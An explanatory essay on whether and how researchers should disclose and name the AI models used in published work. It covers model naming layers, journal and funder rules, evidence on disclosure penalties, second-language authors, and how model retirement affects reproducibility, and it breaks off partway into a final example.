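# Naming the AI models used in published research: reasons for and against, and the rules of journals and funders

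## What an AI disclosure is and what a model's name identifies

An AI disclosure is a statement, in a research paper or on a form submitted with it, of whether and how the authors used artificial intelligence. It nearly always concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text, code or proofs in reply to instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known chat product built on such models, in November 2022, and within weeks publishers were drafting rules about it. Most journals now ask for a disclosure, but there is less agreement on how much it should contain, and in particular on whether authors should name the model they used and how precisely.

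In November 2026, two computer scientists at the University of Maryland disclosed their use of AI in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026). The paper gives a new method for finding the shortest route from one point of a network to all the others, with an expected running time only slightly longer than it takes to read the network in. An "AI Acknowledgement" of a few lines follows some eighty pages of proofs, just before the references. It states that OpenAI's "GPT Astra 6.2 and GPT Astra 6" assisted with "the development of ..." and with drafting, and that "Gemini Neon and GPT Sol" (Gemini is Google's line of models) helped with the writing. The authors take responsibility for the results and have published files in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

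A reader learns a fair amount from this, but Gholami and Hajiaghayi do not say which of several models called Sol they used, what instructions and settings they gave the models, or which proofs the models worked on. Whether they should have included these details depends partly on what they used the models for.

### What a model can be doing in a paper

Many authors use a model only to improve the grammar of their own text or to translate it. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, distinguish this from asking a model to write new text from scratch. They grant that one use could shade into the other, but think the distinction holds because a model delivers what its user requests. That seems a little optimistic, since a model asked to make a paragraph clearer can easily change a claim in it. Cheng, Calhoun and Reedy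 (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted academic writing*, put more weight on what the author does with the output. They call it ethically acceptable to have a model restructure existing text, "ethically contingent" to have it outline, summarize or brainstorm, and "ethically suspect" to have it draft from scratch or interpret data.

A model serves as a research tool, rather than a language aid, when it contributes to the evidence or the argument, for example by interpreting data, analysing measurements, writing the code for a simulation or finding a step in a proof. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules Hosseini and colleagues quote, tells authors to describe writing help in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. In the Maryland paper, the Astra models served in both roles, and Gemini Neon and GPT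 Sol served only as language aids.

A model can also be the object of study. Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Athaluri and colleagues, who had ChatGPT write 50 research protocols with references and then checked the references. Of these, 38% had a wrong or invented DOI (the permanent code that identifies an article), and 16% pointed to articles that did not exist. Those percentages were measured on one model at one time, so readers who don't know which model it was can't tell whether they apply to the one they use. Readers lose very little by not knowing the model when it only proofread the paper.

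### The layers behind a name

A name in a paper can refer to anything from a whole company to one fixed piece of software. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the Maryland paper, has names at every level in that range. The details below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for developers, and *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a page for ChatGPT users.

| Layer | Example | What can still differ |
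| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | OpenAI | Any model the company offers |
| Chat product | ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and others |
| Model family | GPT-6 | Astra, Sol, Terra or Luna |
| Model name | GPT-6 Astra | The exact release behind the name |
| Snapshot | `gpt-6-astra` | Settings, and the software around the model |
| Settings | Reasoning effort: low, medium, high, xhigh or max | Instructions, attached files, tools |

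The name "ChatGPT" reveals very little about which model was used, because it refers to a service that offers several. Someone without a subscription gets GPT-5.6 Luna, a subscriber may get GPT-6 Sol, and the Pro setting on some plans uses GPT-6 Astra. Two authors who both write "we used ChatGPT" may therefore have used models from different generations.

The label in a chat menu does not always identify the model. A user who picks "GPT-6" in the chat window gets GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra at Pro. The menu does not show the word Sol, so an author who copied the label would name the model family but not the specific model. The model can also change partway through a piece of work. A subscriber to the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

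The Maryland acknowledgement has the opposite gap, because "GPT Sol" is a model line without a number. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, all available at once. Such slips are easy to make, even for people writing about disclosure. Cheng and colleagues asked a chatbot for a list of ethical uses of ChatGPT in medical writing and printed its reply. They call the chatbot "ChatGPT 4.0" in the text and "ChatGPT 4o" in the caption to that reply, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were different models.

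A snapshot is more specific than a model name. It is one fixed release, identified by a dated or numbered string. OpenAI tells developers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a more general name, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the user changing anything. The two can look exactly alike. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a single undated string under a combined heading for snapshots and aliases. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` a snapshot, as is the convention for the company's older models. From its 4.6 generation on, names without a date are themselves snapshots, and Anthropic says it is a common misconception that they switch to the newest version. An author therefore has to look up the provider's convention to know what an undated string identifies.

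Even a true snapshot fixes only the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can change over time, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. Sometimes the effect is large, because a different model answers. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of its strongest models, most Claude applications pass questions that trigger the model's biology safeguards to Claude Opus 5, and those that trigger its cybersecurity safeguards to Opus 4.8. A biologist who chose Fable 5.2 and named it in the methods section could be describing answers that came partly from Opus 5.

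All of these are closed models, which people can use only through a service that the owner runs or licenses. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a research group can keep the exact file it used.

The last layer is the settings, and the main one now is reasoning effort, which governs how much work a model does before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer can change it during a conversation, so there may be no single value to report. Another setting, temperature, controls how random a model's choice of words is. The guide tells developers to remove it from requests that use any reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning effort, so its users have no temperature to report, though authors working with older models often did.

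### How disclosure took the place of authorship

The present rules grew out of a dispute about crediting AI models as authors. In January 2023, Stokel-Walker counted at least four papers and preprints that did so in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, a news story for *Nature*. ChatGPT was one of twelve authors of a preprint about its use in medical education. It was also a co-author of an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice*, whose editor-in-chief called this an oversight and promised a correction. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive of a drug-discovery company, listed it as co-author of an article in *Oncoscience*. The fourth paper, which listed OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 as an author, had appeared on a French preprint server in June 2022, and a journal had since accepted it.

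Editors quickly refused to accept LLMs as authors, mostly for the same reason. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, told Stokel-Walker that authorship carries accountability for the work, which no one can effectively apply to an LLM. Matt Hodgkinson of the UK Research Integrity Office, speaking personally, said that a chatbot might well make a significant scholarly contribution but cannot agree to be an author or take responsibility for its part. His objection still applies now that models contribute to proofs, whereas one based on the poor quality of early chatbots would have weakened.

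Barring AI tools from authorship did not settle what authors should do about the help they had received from them. Skipper said to document it in the methods or acknowledgements. The *Science* journals were stricter at first, announcing a complete ban on text-generating algorithms in January 2023, according to Chemistry World. Later that year, according to Hosseini and colleagues, *Science* was asking authors who used AI to note it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) complained that publishers had avoided the ordinary question of whether authors may write with a chatbot and had instead addressed whether it can be an author, which few people were asking.

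That complaint was fair about the first announcements but less fair about the statement that most publishers came to follow. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers, issued that short statement on 13 February 2023. COPE (2023) held that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. It also said that authors who use them for writing, images or data must disclose "how the AI tool was used and which tool was used". In February 2023, "ChatGPT" was more or less enough to identify the tool. It no longer is, and the statement does not specify how far down the layers an author's disclosure should go.

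### Authorship, citation and acknowledgement

An AI disclosure describes how a piece of work came about, without implying that the model deserves credit. People still confuse disclosure with related practices such as the byline, which identifies who is responsible for the work.

The difference matters most when a model has done a great deal. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, discusses a paper on a geometry problem of Paul Erdős that an internal OpenAI model had helped to settle. The paper's only listed author is "OpenAI". The post compares this with the physics paper on the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end, and suggests that OpenAI should likewise list its people if it publishes. Once a company releases a model, however, the post considers the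 model a tool. In its view, a mathematician who solves a problem with a released model, even with a single prompt, should disclose the model's role but need not list the company as a co-author.

The post then imagines a researcher who writes a paper by email with a student and discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and returning the replies. The student should come off the author list, but a paper with one author "would feel strange", because the byline alone would suggest that one person did everything. A disclosure can correct that impression without listing the student or ChatGPT as an author.

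A citation sends readers to a source they can consult. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, told Stokel-Walker that using AI-generated text "without proper citation" could count as plagiarism, which treats the chatbot as such a source. A chatbot fits that role poorly, because a second reader who puts the same question to the same model may get a different answer, and the idea in the answer may belong to someone whose paper was in the model's training data. Hosseini and colleagues raise the latter concern about text that a model writes from scratch, because such text obscures where its ideas came from. Naming the model doesn't show where they came from, so authors still have to find the earlier work and cite it.

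Finally, "acknowledgement" can mean a kind of statement or the section of a paper where authors thank colleagues and funders. Many authors also put their AI disclosure in that section, as Gholami and Hajiaghayi did. Cheng and colleagues prefer the methods section because, they argue, fewer readers reach the end of a paper.

### Three separate questions

Apart from the question of authorship, an author has to decide whether to disclose the use of AI, whether to name the product or model, and whether to record the exact version, meaning the snapshot and the settings. Publishing a snapshot string also reveals the model and that AI was used, but an author can disclose the use of AI without naming the model or version.

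Hosseini and colleagues propose a disclosure of that sort for writing help. Authors could choose to tick machine-readable boxes such as "Grammar Check" or "Style Enhancement", which readers would see only after publication. These examples describe kinds of use and don't name a product. The researchers expect most authors to use a blanket sentence, "ChatGPT was used to improve the readability of the text", which names a product but not a model. The geometry paper is a more unusual case because its model has no public name.

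Gholami and Hajiaghayi disclosed that they used AI. They gave complete names for the two Astra releases but an incomplete one for Sol, and they recorded no snapshot or settings. These omissions barely matter for the correctness of the shortest-path theorem, because anyone who doubts the proof can run the Lean files, and the result is the same whichever model suggested the steps. The paper is much less useful to someone who wants to know what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in algorithm design, because Gholami and Hajiaghayi do not say which of the proofs it helped with or how much of the work was their own.

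## Deciding whether a use of AI has to be disclosed at all

Four hypothetical authors have each used a large language model once. The first had it correct the grammar of a finished manuscript, the second had it draft the introduction, and the third had it write the data analysis code. The fourth asked it how to prove a lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) and got an idea that worked. People argue most about whether the grammar correction has to be disclosed, but the other cases are less settled than they look.

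The usual reasons for disclosure do not apply equally to all four uses. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* lists fair credit, information that readers need to evaluate and reproduce the work, a record for anyone who later has to investigate a problem, and trust that the research met proper standards. Correcting a comma hardly affects any of these. For the proof idea, the reason is mostly credit, because readers can check the proof itself, as in the Maryland paper. For the analysis code, it is mostly evaluation, since few readers care who typed the code but many would want to know what might be wrong with it. The introduction is harder to judge because no result depends on it, yet it makes claims about earlier work and cites papers, and models sometimes invent both.

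### Where to draw the line

Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, would make disclosure mandatory only when the use of AI is both intentional and substantial. A use is intentional when someone employs the AI directly for a specific purpose, which presumably excludes AI that runs unnoticed inside a search engine. It is substantial when it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports or elaborates on the findings, or when it directly affects the content of the research or the publication. Their specific criteria are narrower than that last condition, which, taken literally, would cover a changed comma. Under these criteria, authors must disclose if they used AI to make decisions that directly affect the results, or to generate or analyse content, data or images.

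Disclosure is mandatory for the drafted introduction, which is generated content, and for the data analysis, whose code is generated content that also processes the data. It is optional for grammar correction, because Resnik and Hosseini do not count editing existing text "for grammar, spelling or organization" as substantial. Including organization is lenient, since reordering an argument can change it. The proof idea is harder to classify, because the paper may contain no generated text if the author took a one-line hint and wrote the proof alone. But the hint supplied part of the argument for the conclusion, which fits the general definition of substantial use, so disclosure seems mandatory there too.

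Hosseini and colleagues, who want disclosure of writing help to be voluntary, explain in more detail why they would exempt help with grammar. They used to favour mandatory disclosure, and their paper reconsiders their earlier reasons. One was that authors should not take credit for a machine's work, but they now think the credit due for polishing is becoming too small to need acknowledgement. Another was that disclosure would let readers consider the model's weaknesses when judging a text. Readers would need to know which sentences the model touched and what instructions it had, and few people can keep such a record while they write. Hosseini and colleagues expect most authors to provide a blanket sentence instead, which would not help readers evaluate the text. Editors do need disclosures to enforce bans on particular uses, but Hosseini and colleagues know of no journal that bans help with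 grammar and style.

Hosseini and colleagues also argue that journals cannot enforce a disclosure requirement, because nobody can reliably detect AI help with writing. This seems the weakest part of their case. An editor can't detect a model's contribution to a proof either, but they exempt only writing help. Journals also rely on authors to report conflicts of interest honestly, and mostly cannot check.

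*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes separate disclosure rules for journals and readers instead of a single threshold. Authors would tell the journal about every use of AI when they submit, and would tell readers more the likelier it is that the AI influenced the scientific material. The proposal has four tiers. In the lowest, which covers grammar and spelling, the paper itself may need no statement, while authors who used AI for major writing or for drawing conclusions have to describe this clearly in the paper. An author whose uses fall into several tiers follows the highest one, and readers could ask to see what the editors were told. This spares readers pointless statements about grammar, but it doesn't help authors who are worried about the editor, who decides whether to accept the paper.

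Some venues set no threshold for disclosure. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that AAAI and IEEE, two large societies in computing and engineering, ask authors to disclose any use. From 2027 the machine learning conference ICLR requires a section on AI use in every submission, according to Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, so an author who used none presumably has to say so. The argument for declaring non-use is that readers can't otherwise tell whether an author used no AI, thought the use too small to mention, or hid it. A rule without a threshold also saves authors from judging whether their use was substantial.

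The drawback is that people may stop writing disclosure statements carefully. Among 12,577 disclosures in submissions to ICLR 2026, Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph text in 95 papers, including an assurance that the model had played no part in the ideas or the experimental design. Overlapping authorship between the papers did not explain the repetition, and software that estimates whether text is AI-generated flagged the statement itself. Nearly half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. When Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, respondents considered this detail the least necessary.

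Respondents to the same survey rated how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). The average was 2.95, with wide disagreement. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that venues make disclosure mandatory for tasks that score 3.5 or more, recommended from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional below that. Disclosure would then be mandatory for proposing new hypotheses (3.54), recommended for creating or editing code (2.96) and for drafting parts of a paper, and optional for editing for readability. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely, and fell by slightly less when the author led and checked closely. Respondents came through professional networks and mailing lists, so they probably care more about disclosure than most of their colleagues do.

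The table applies these standards to the four cases. Neither Aldawsari nor the survey mentions proofs, so their two entries for proofs are interpretations of more general wording.

| Use of the model | Resnik and Hosseini | Aldawsari (in the paper itself) | Mohapatra and Pruthi | Declare everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar correction | Optional | May not be needed | Optional | Yes |
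| Drafted introduction | Mandatory | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| AI-written analysis code | Mandatory | Yes, in detail | Recommended | Yes |
| Proof idea | Mandatory | Yes, in detail | Mandatory, if it is like a new hypothesis | Yes |

The computer scientists are surprisingly relaxed about disclosing AI-written code. Perhaps they now regard it as ordinary, and much of the code in a computer science paper is easy to rerun. Requiring disclosure seems right for a clinical study, where an error in the analysis could reverse the finding and the data may be confidential.

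### Spellcheckers, statistics packages and supervisors

Much of the case for a high threshold rests on comparing models with tools that nobody discloses. Hosseini and colleagues mention dictionaries, thesauruses and word processors, as well as the post office that carries a project's samples, which is essential to the work but isn't acknowledged. Su (2026), in *Don't credit the LLM*, a blog post about office work, compares people who announce their use of a model to a writer who names the spellchecker used for every piece, or a pilot who tells passengers which version of the avionics software is running.

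Using a model to correct grammar is similar to using a spellchecker only if the author checks every change. A traditional spellchecker marks a word and changes it only if the author accepts the correction. A model usually returns the whole paragraph, so the author has to find the changes and could paste the result back without reading it.

Researchers commonly name their statistics packages in the methods section, often with the version number, because the numbers in the paper depend on them. Comparing AI to other tools therefore supports disclosing when it wrote the analysis code. The need is, if anything, greater for AI, because a package runs a documented procedure that thousands of people have used, whereas a model may write a new script that only the author has run. Publishing the script would help readers more than a sentence about AI, since they could look for errors themselves, but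 they would still learn from the sentence that the code may be worth checking.

An anonymous commenter in The Philosophers' Cocoon's *How reviewers think about (journal-permitted and) declared AI usage* (2025), a blog discussion among philosophers, compares AI help to a PhD supervisor's. The commenter finds it ridiculous to require disclosure of anything a supervisor would also do, since authors need not disclose a supervisor's help. This is persuasive for word choices but much less so for the proof idea. Authors routinely thank people for comments on a draft, and someone who supplied the key step of a proof would expect at least a mention and quite possibly authorship. Under the conventions for human help, the author who got the lemma from a model should therefore say so.

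Su's main objection is that credit and accountability go together, so people who credit a tool dilute their own accountability for the work. A disclosure need not credit anyone, but what authors write gives Su's concern some support. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of respondents expected a disclosure to include a statement that the authors take responsibility. Only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of those at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, included one.

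### What journal editors expect

Editors also find these distinctions hard to apply to real submissions. For *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025) interviewed 18 editors by video between January and May 2025. Fourteen worked at journals on the education of health professionals and four at general medical journals. Half were editors-in-chief and the rest deputy or associate editors, and all but one had more than ten years' experience. Fourteen of the 18 brought anonymized disclosures from their own journals to discuss.

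Most of the editors wanted authors to name the tool, describe the task it did, and state that they take responsibility. They did not think spelling and grammar checks needed disclosing, because such tools have "been around forever". All thought substantial use did, but they defined it differently. Some defined it as "intellectual" work, and one called the distinction between superficial and substantive use "a very gray line". One editor wondered about authors who have a model criticize a draft as a mock referee, and suspected that they rarely mention it. This use might change a paper's argument without leaving any AI-written words in it, much as the proof idea does.

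They disagreed more openly about how much detail is enough. Some wanted full transparency, including the prompts (the instructions given to the model). Others wanted more detail when the AI had more effect on the paper. One would not care about the prompt behind a summary abstract but would be interested if a model had written the first draft of the discussion section. Several cited reproducibility, and one said that a good disclosure should allow replication. Another disagreed because the same prompt can give different answers twice in a row. That objection holds for a chat about phrasing but not for analysis code, which readers can rerun even if the model would not write it the same way again.

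The editors insisted that their journals did not mean to punish anyone for disclosing. One described a submission form with a promise that ticking the AI box will not affect the decision, but said that colleagues had still wanted to discuss papers because the authors used AI. "I think we're talking out of both sides of our mouth," the editor said. Nearly half of the editors did not know how authors were asked about AI in their own submission system. Most believed that referees do not see the answer, though they were not certain.

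Eighteen people, mostly from one specialty, cannot represent editors in general, and many of those in health education had seen few disclosures. Still, an author who wrongly guesses whether a use must be disclosed may be no more confused than the editor. In a survey of another field, *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* (2025), respondents also broadly agreed that disclosure matters but disagreed about how to fit it into research practice.

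### What disclosure costs the author

The best-known evidence of a penalty for disclosure comes from 13 experiments published in 2025 by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, business school professors at the University of Arizona. The more than 5,000 participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI. Trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20% in three of the settings, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In one experiment, described in Glessmer's (2025) reading notes on the paper, students judged an instructor who disclosed grading with AI, disclosed the help of a teaching assistant, or disclosed nothing. The effect held for different wordings and for both voluntary and mandatory disclosure, according to the journal's newsletter, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*.

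In a summary for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that staying silent about AI use and being found out later seems to erode trust even more than disclosing it. They leave open whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI use spreads. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss of trust to three impressions: that the person works in an unusual way, is less committed to the job, and has produced something less authentically their own. The first impression should weaken as more people use AI at work, but there is less reason to expect that of the other two.

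These experiments measured trust in a person, whereas a referee rates a manuscript. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested ratings of writing in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* They collected 407 short argumentative essays and stories, some written by people alone, some edited with ChatGPT and some drafted by it. They then had 786 American crowd workers each rate six pieces from one to five stars, and told about half of the workers how the writer had used AI. Disclosure significantly lowered the ratings of AI-drafted essays and stories. When the AI had only edited, disclosure lowered the ratings of stories but made no significant difference to those of essays, which are more like research papers.

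The size of the penalty depended on the rater. Disclosure lowered the rating of an AI-drafted essay by 0.32 stars among people confident in their own writing, and by 0.39 among those less familiar with ChatGPT. Raters also disagreed more about AI-drafted essays once they knew AI had been used. An author facing two or three referees would have reason to fear that unpredictability as well as the lower average. However, the AI-drafted pieces scored higher than the unassisted ones before disclosure, and may have stayed ahead after it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the writers had chosen whether to use AI.

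Readers with research training reacted differently. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine learning papers to 69 people with relevant expertise, most of whom held or were pursuing doctorates. Each abstract was the human-written original, a version edited by a small open-weight model (Llama 3.1 8B), or one that the model had written from the full paper. About half of the participants were told which kind they were reading. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance. On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust in the edited abstracts was 0.28 among those who guessed and 0.83 among those who were told. Average trust in the human-written abstracts was 0.38 among those who guessed and 0.78 among those who were told.

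Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure helped even the fully AI-written abstracts, but their trust estimates for these were nearly the same without disclosure (0.51) as with it (0.54). The experts who were not told had to guess whether AI was used, and that task invited suspicion that an ordinary reader of a paper with no disclosure might not have. The results for human-written and edited abstracts may therefore mostly show that people like having a suspicion settled. Still, the experts did not mark down the AI-written text once they knew. In *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, disclosure did not make readers distrust AI-generated text either. The penalty for disclosing AI use seems harder to remove in creative writing, where *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that it persisted despite several attempts to reduce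 it.

The most direct test of how disclosing AI use affects reviews of real submissions used AI reviewers. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the text of the AI-use section, and had six AI models review the different versions, producing 23,652 reviews. Disclosing that AI had helped with writing, code or research (such as interpreting results) made no significant difference to scores compared with stating that no AI was used. The average differences were between −0.07 and +0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10.

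Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when a statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered its rating by 0.48 points when asked only for a rating. In a simulated conference that accepted 27.4% of papers on a single AI review, the share of accepted papers that the significant penalties caused to be rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than the share a second review would have rejected anyway. All six reviewers lowered their ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything.

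For the four authors, the experiments give little sign of a penalty for correcting grammar in an argumentative text. The AI-drafted introduction is more likely to be penalized, at least by lay readers. AI reviewers did not penalize AI-written code or research help when the authors said they had checked the work. How human referees would respond is still unknown, and Leysen and colleagues say they know of no study that tests whether the disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of a shared norm for reading such statements, so each referee can take one as a sign of little effort, as a sign of weak originality, or as unimportant.

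Authors have an incentive not to disclose AI use, because a referee would often not notice it. In *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that 17 experienced reviewers for human-computer interaction conferences struggled to tell AI-assisted passages from unassisted ones. Leysen and colleagues think that referees should judge the data, the code and the analysis, whoever or whatever produced them. They suggest that venues collect AI-use statements without showing them to AI reviewers.

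### Authors writing in a second language

Disclosure rules might burden some authors more than others. Authors who write in a second language have more reason to use a model for grammar, so they would have to disclose more often under a rule that covers grammar. Hosseini and colleagues add that a disclosure can suggest to a referee that English is not the author's first language, and they cite research reporting bias against such authors. Disclosure could therefore expose these authors to the bias they were trying to avoid by using a model, and make it harder for them to compete on the quality of their research.

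One such author wrote to The Philosophers' Cocoon after a journal asked for a declaration of any AI tool used for any purpose. The author had declared using one only to polish the language, and wondered whether referees would think less of the paper. The first commenter to reply would be "slightly negatively disposed" towards the manuscript, and would rather read awkward phrasing than prose that AI had extensively smoothed. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it directly answers the question that the experiments leave open. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) also describes the opposite fear, that an author with important data and clumsy English may worry a journal will ask why they did not use AI.

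Some people who write in a second language don't want an exemption. Another commenter on the blog, also a non-native speaker, thinks AI can help with linguistic injustice but points out that phrasing and structuring arguments is a large part of the skill in analytic philosophy. A model that reorganizes a draft may be supplying some of that skill. This is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow in fields where the writing is part of the contribution, and it counts against including "organization".

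Journals could also hide the statement until publication, as with the checkboxes that Hosseini and colleagues propose. Mohapatra and Pruthi would mask disclosures of language help during review. This would keep the statement from referees, but not from an editor who can see the form. Saying nothing also has risks for these authors, because readers sometimes take unusual English as a sign of AI. In the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, one participant thought a human-written abstract was the work of a non-English speaker or perhaps an LLM. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that an honest statement made in advance can serve as evidence if a detector later flags a paper wrongly.

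Translation needs separate treatment. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey rated it 3.31, well above grammar and also above code, and Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that a translating model could introduce subtle errors. An author who writes a paper in Portuguese and has a model translate it relies on the model for the meaning of every sentence, and may not know English well enough to catch mistakes. Readers have more reason to want this disclosed than a few grammar corrections. Hiding the disclosure until publication would protect the author and still let readers see it.

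## Reasons to name the model and record its version

The main reason to name the model and its version, rather than only disclose that AI was used, is that someone may want to repeat the work. This matters most when the model was used to measure something, for example by labelling thousands of documents, and hardly at all when it corrected the grammar. Repeating a measurement requires the same model, and providers replace and withdraw their models quickly.

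### From a moving alias to a retired model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and added two more snapshots that year, in August and November. Developers could request a specific snapshot by its dated name or use the alias `gpt-4o`. At first the alias must have pointed to the May snapshot, the only one available. According to a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, it now points to the August one. A researcher who wrote `gpt-4o` into a script in June 2024 and ran the same script two years later would therefore have used a different snapshot the second time, probably without noticing. A reader who assumed that the alias meant the newest snapshot, from November, would also be wrong.

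The best-known evidence that two snapshots of a model can behave differently comes from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance at recognizing prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that these were openly different versions, not a fixed snapshot that the provider had secretly altered. An author who recorded the version would therefore have given readers the information they needed. A model name ending in "latest" doesn't provide that information, because OpenAI silently updates the models with such names, according to *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*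 (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026).

Companies eventually retire their models. In April 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 23 October. On 14 October it gave notice that it would shut down the other two snapshots on 14 January 2027. After that date nobody will be able to rerun a GPT-4o experiment through the standard service, even if the author carefully recorded the version.

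OpenAI now gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seem to belong in that group, got three months, which is not long to organize a replication. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to offer past models again. If it does, a study could become repeatable again if its paper records the exact snapshot, which is a modest reason to record it even for a model that is about to be retired.

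### How much published research depends on retired models

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in language-processing research. It covered the 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the field's open archive, as of 24 June 2026. The researchers used an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, to list the models run for each paper, leaving out those only cited. They checked 425 of the extracted names by hand and found about 95% accurate. They then repeated the extraction with a second model, which agreed with the first 96.7% of the time. Finally, they looked up when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had announced and carried out the retirement of each closed model.

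The study found that 20,575 papers had run a closed model from one of these three companies, including nearly half of the papers published since 2023. Of the 20,575, 71.6% used at least one version whose retirement the provider had announced, and 34.3% used at least one that the provider had already shut down. Only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. For more than a quarter of the mentions, Dong and colleagues could not identify a dated release, often because the paper gave only "ChatGPT" or another product name.

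The 71.6% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a deprecated model still works until its shutdown date, and a paper that tested ten models counts as soon as one of them is deprecated. The providers had shut down every closed model used in 1,348 papers, or about 7% of the total. The 71.6% is also somewhat uncertain because some papers gave a model name without a snapshot. Dong and colleagues assigned these names the official retirement dates, reasoning that providers usually discontinue a whole line at once. GPT-4o, which appears in 6,502 papers, was an exception. In June, OpenAI had given notice only for its May 2024 snapshot. If the researchers treated every bare "GPT-4o" as deprecated, their figure was somewhat too high then, though OpenAI has since given notice for the rest.

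Probably well over a third of language-processing papers now include a model that no longer runs. OpenAI had scheduled the remaining snapshots of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in September and October 2026, and GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 papers. The share may be lower in other fields, because language-processing researchers often study the newest models for their own sake.

A finding can still be true after its model is retired, and a paper may not be reproducible even if its model still runs. Dong and colleagues cite an attempt by Angermeir and colleagues to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models, none of which could be reproduced in full. Deprecation and dependence on particular versions were only some of the causes, so better version records would have solved at most part of the problem.

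### One experiment reported in three ways

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested how models advise people in acute distress. Four models each advised seven caregivers, played by GPT-4.1, who had learned that day of a relative's dementia diagnosis. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations. The four advisers used between 1.8 and 3.3 times as many words as the caregivers.

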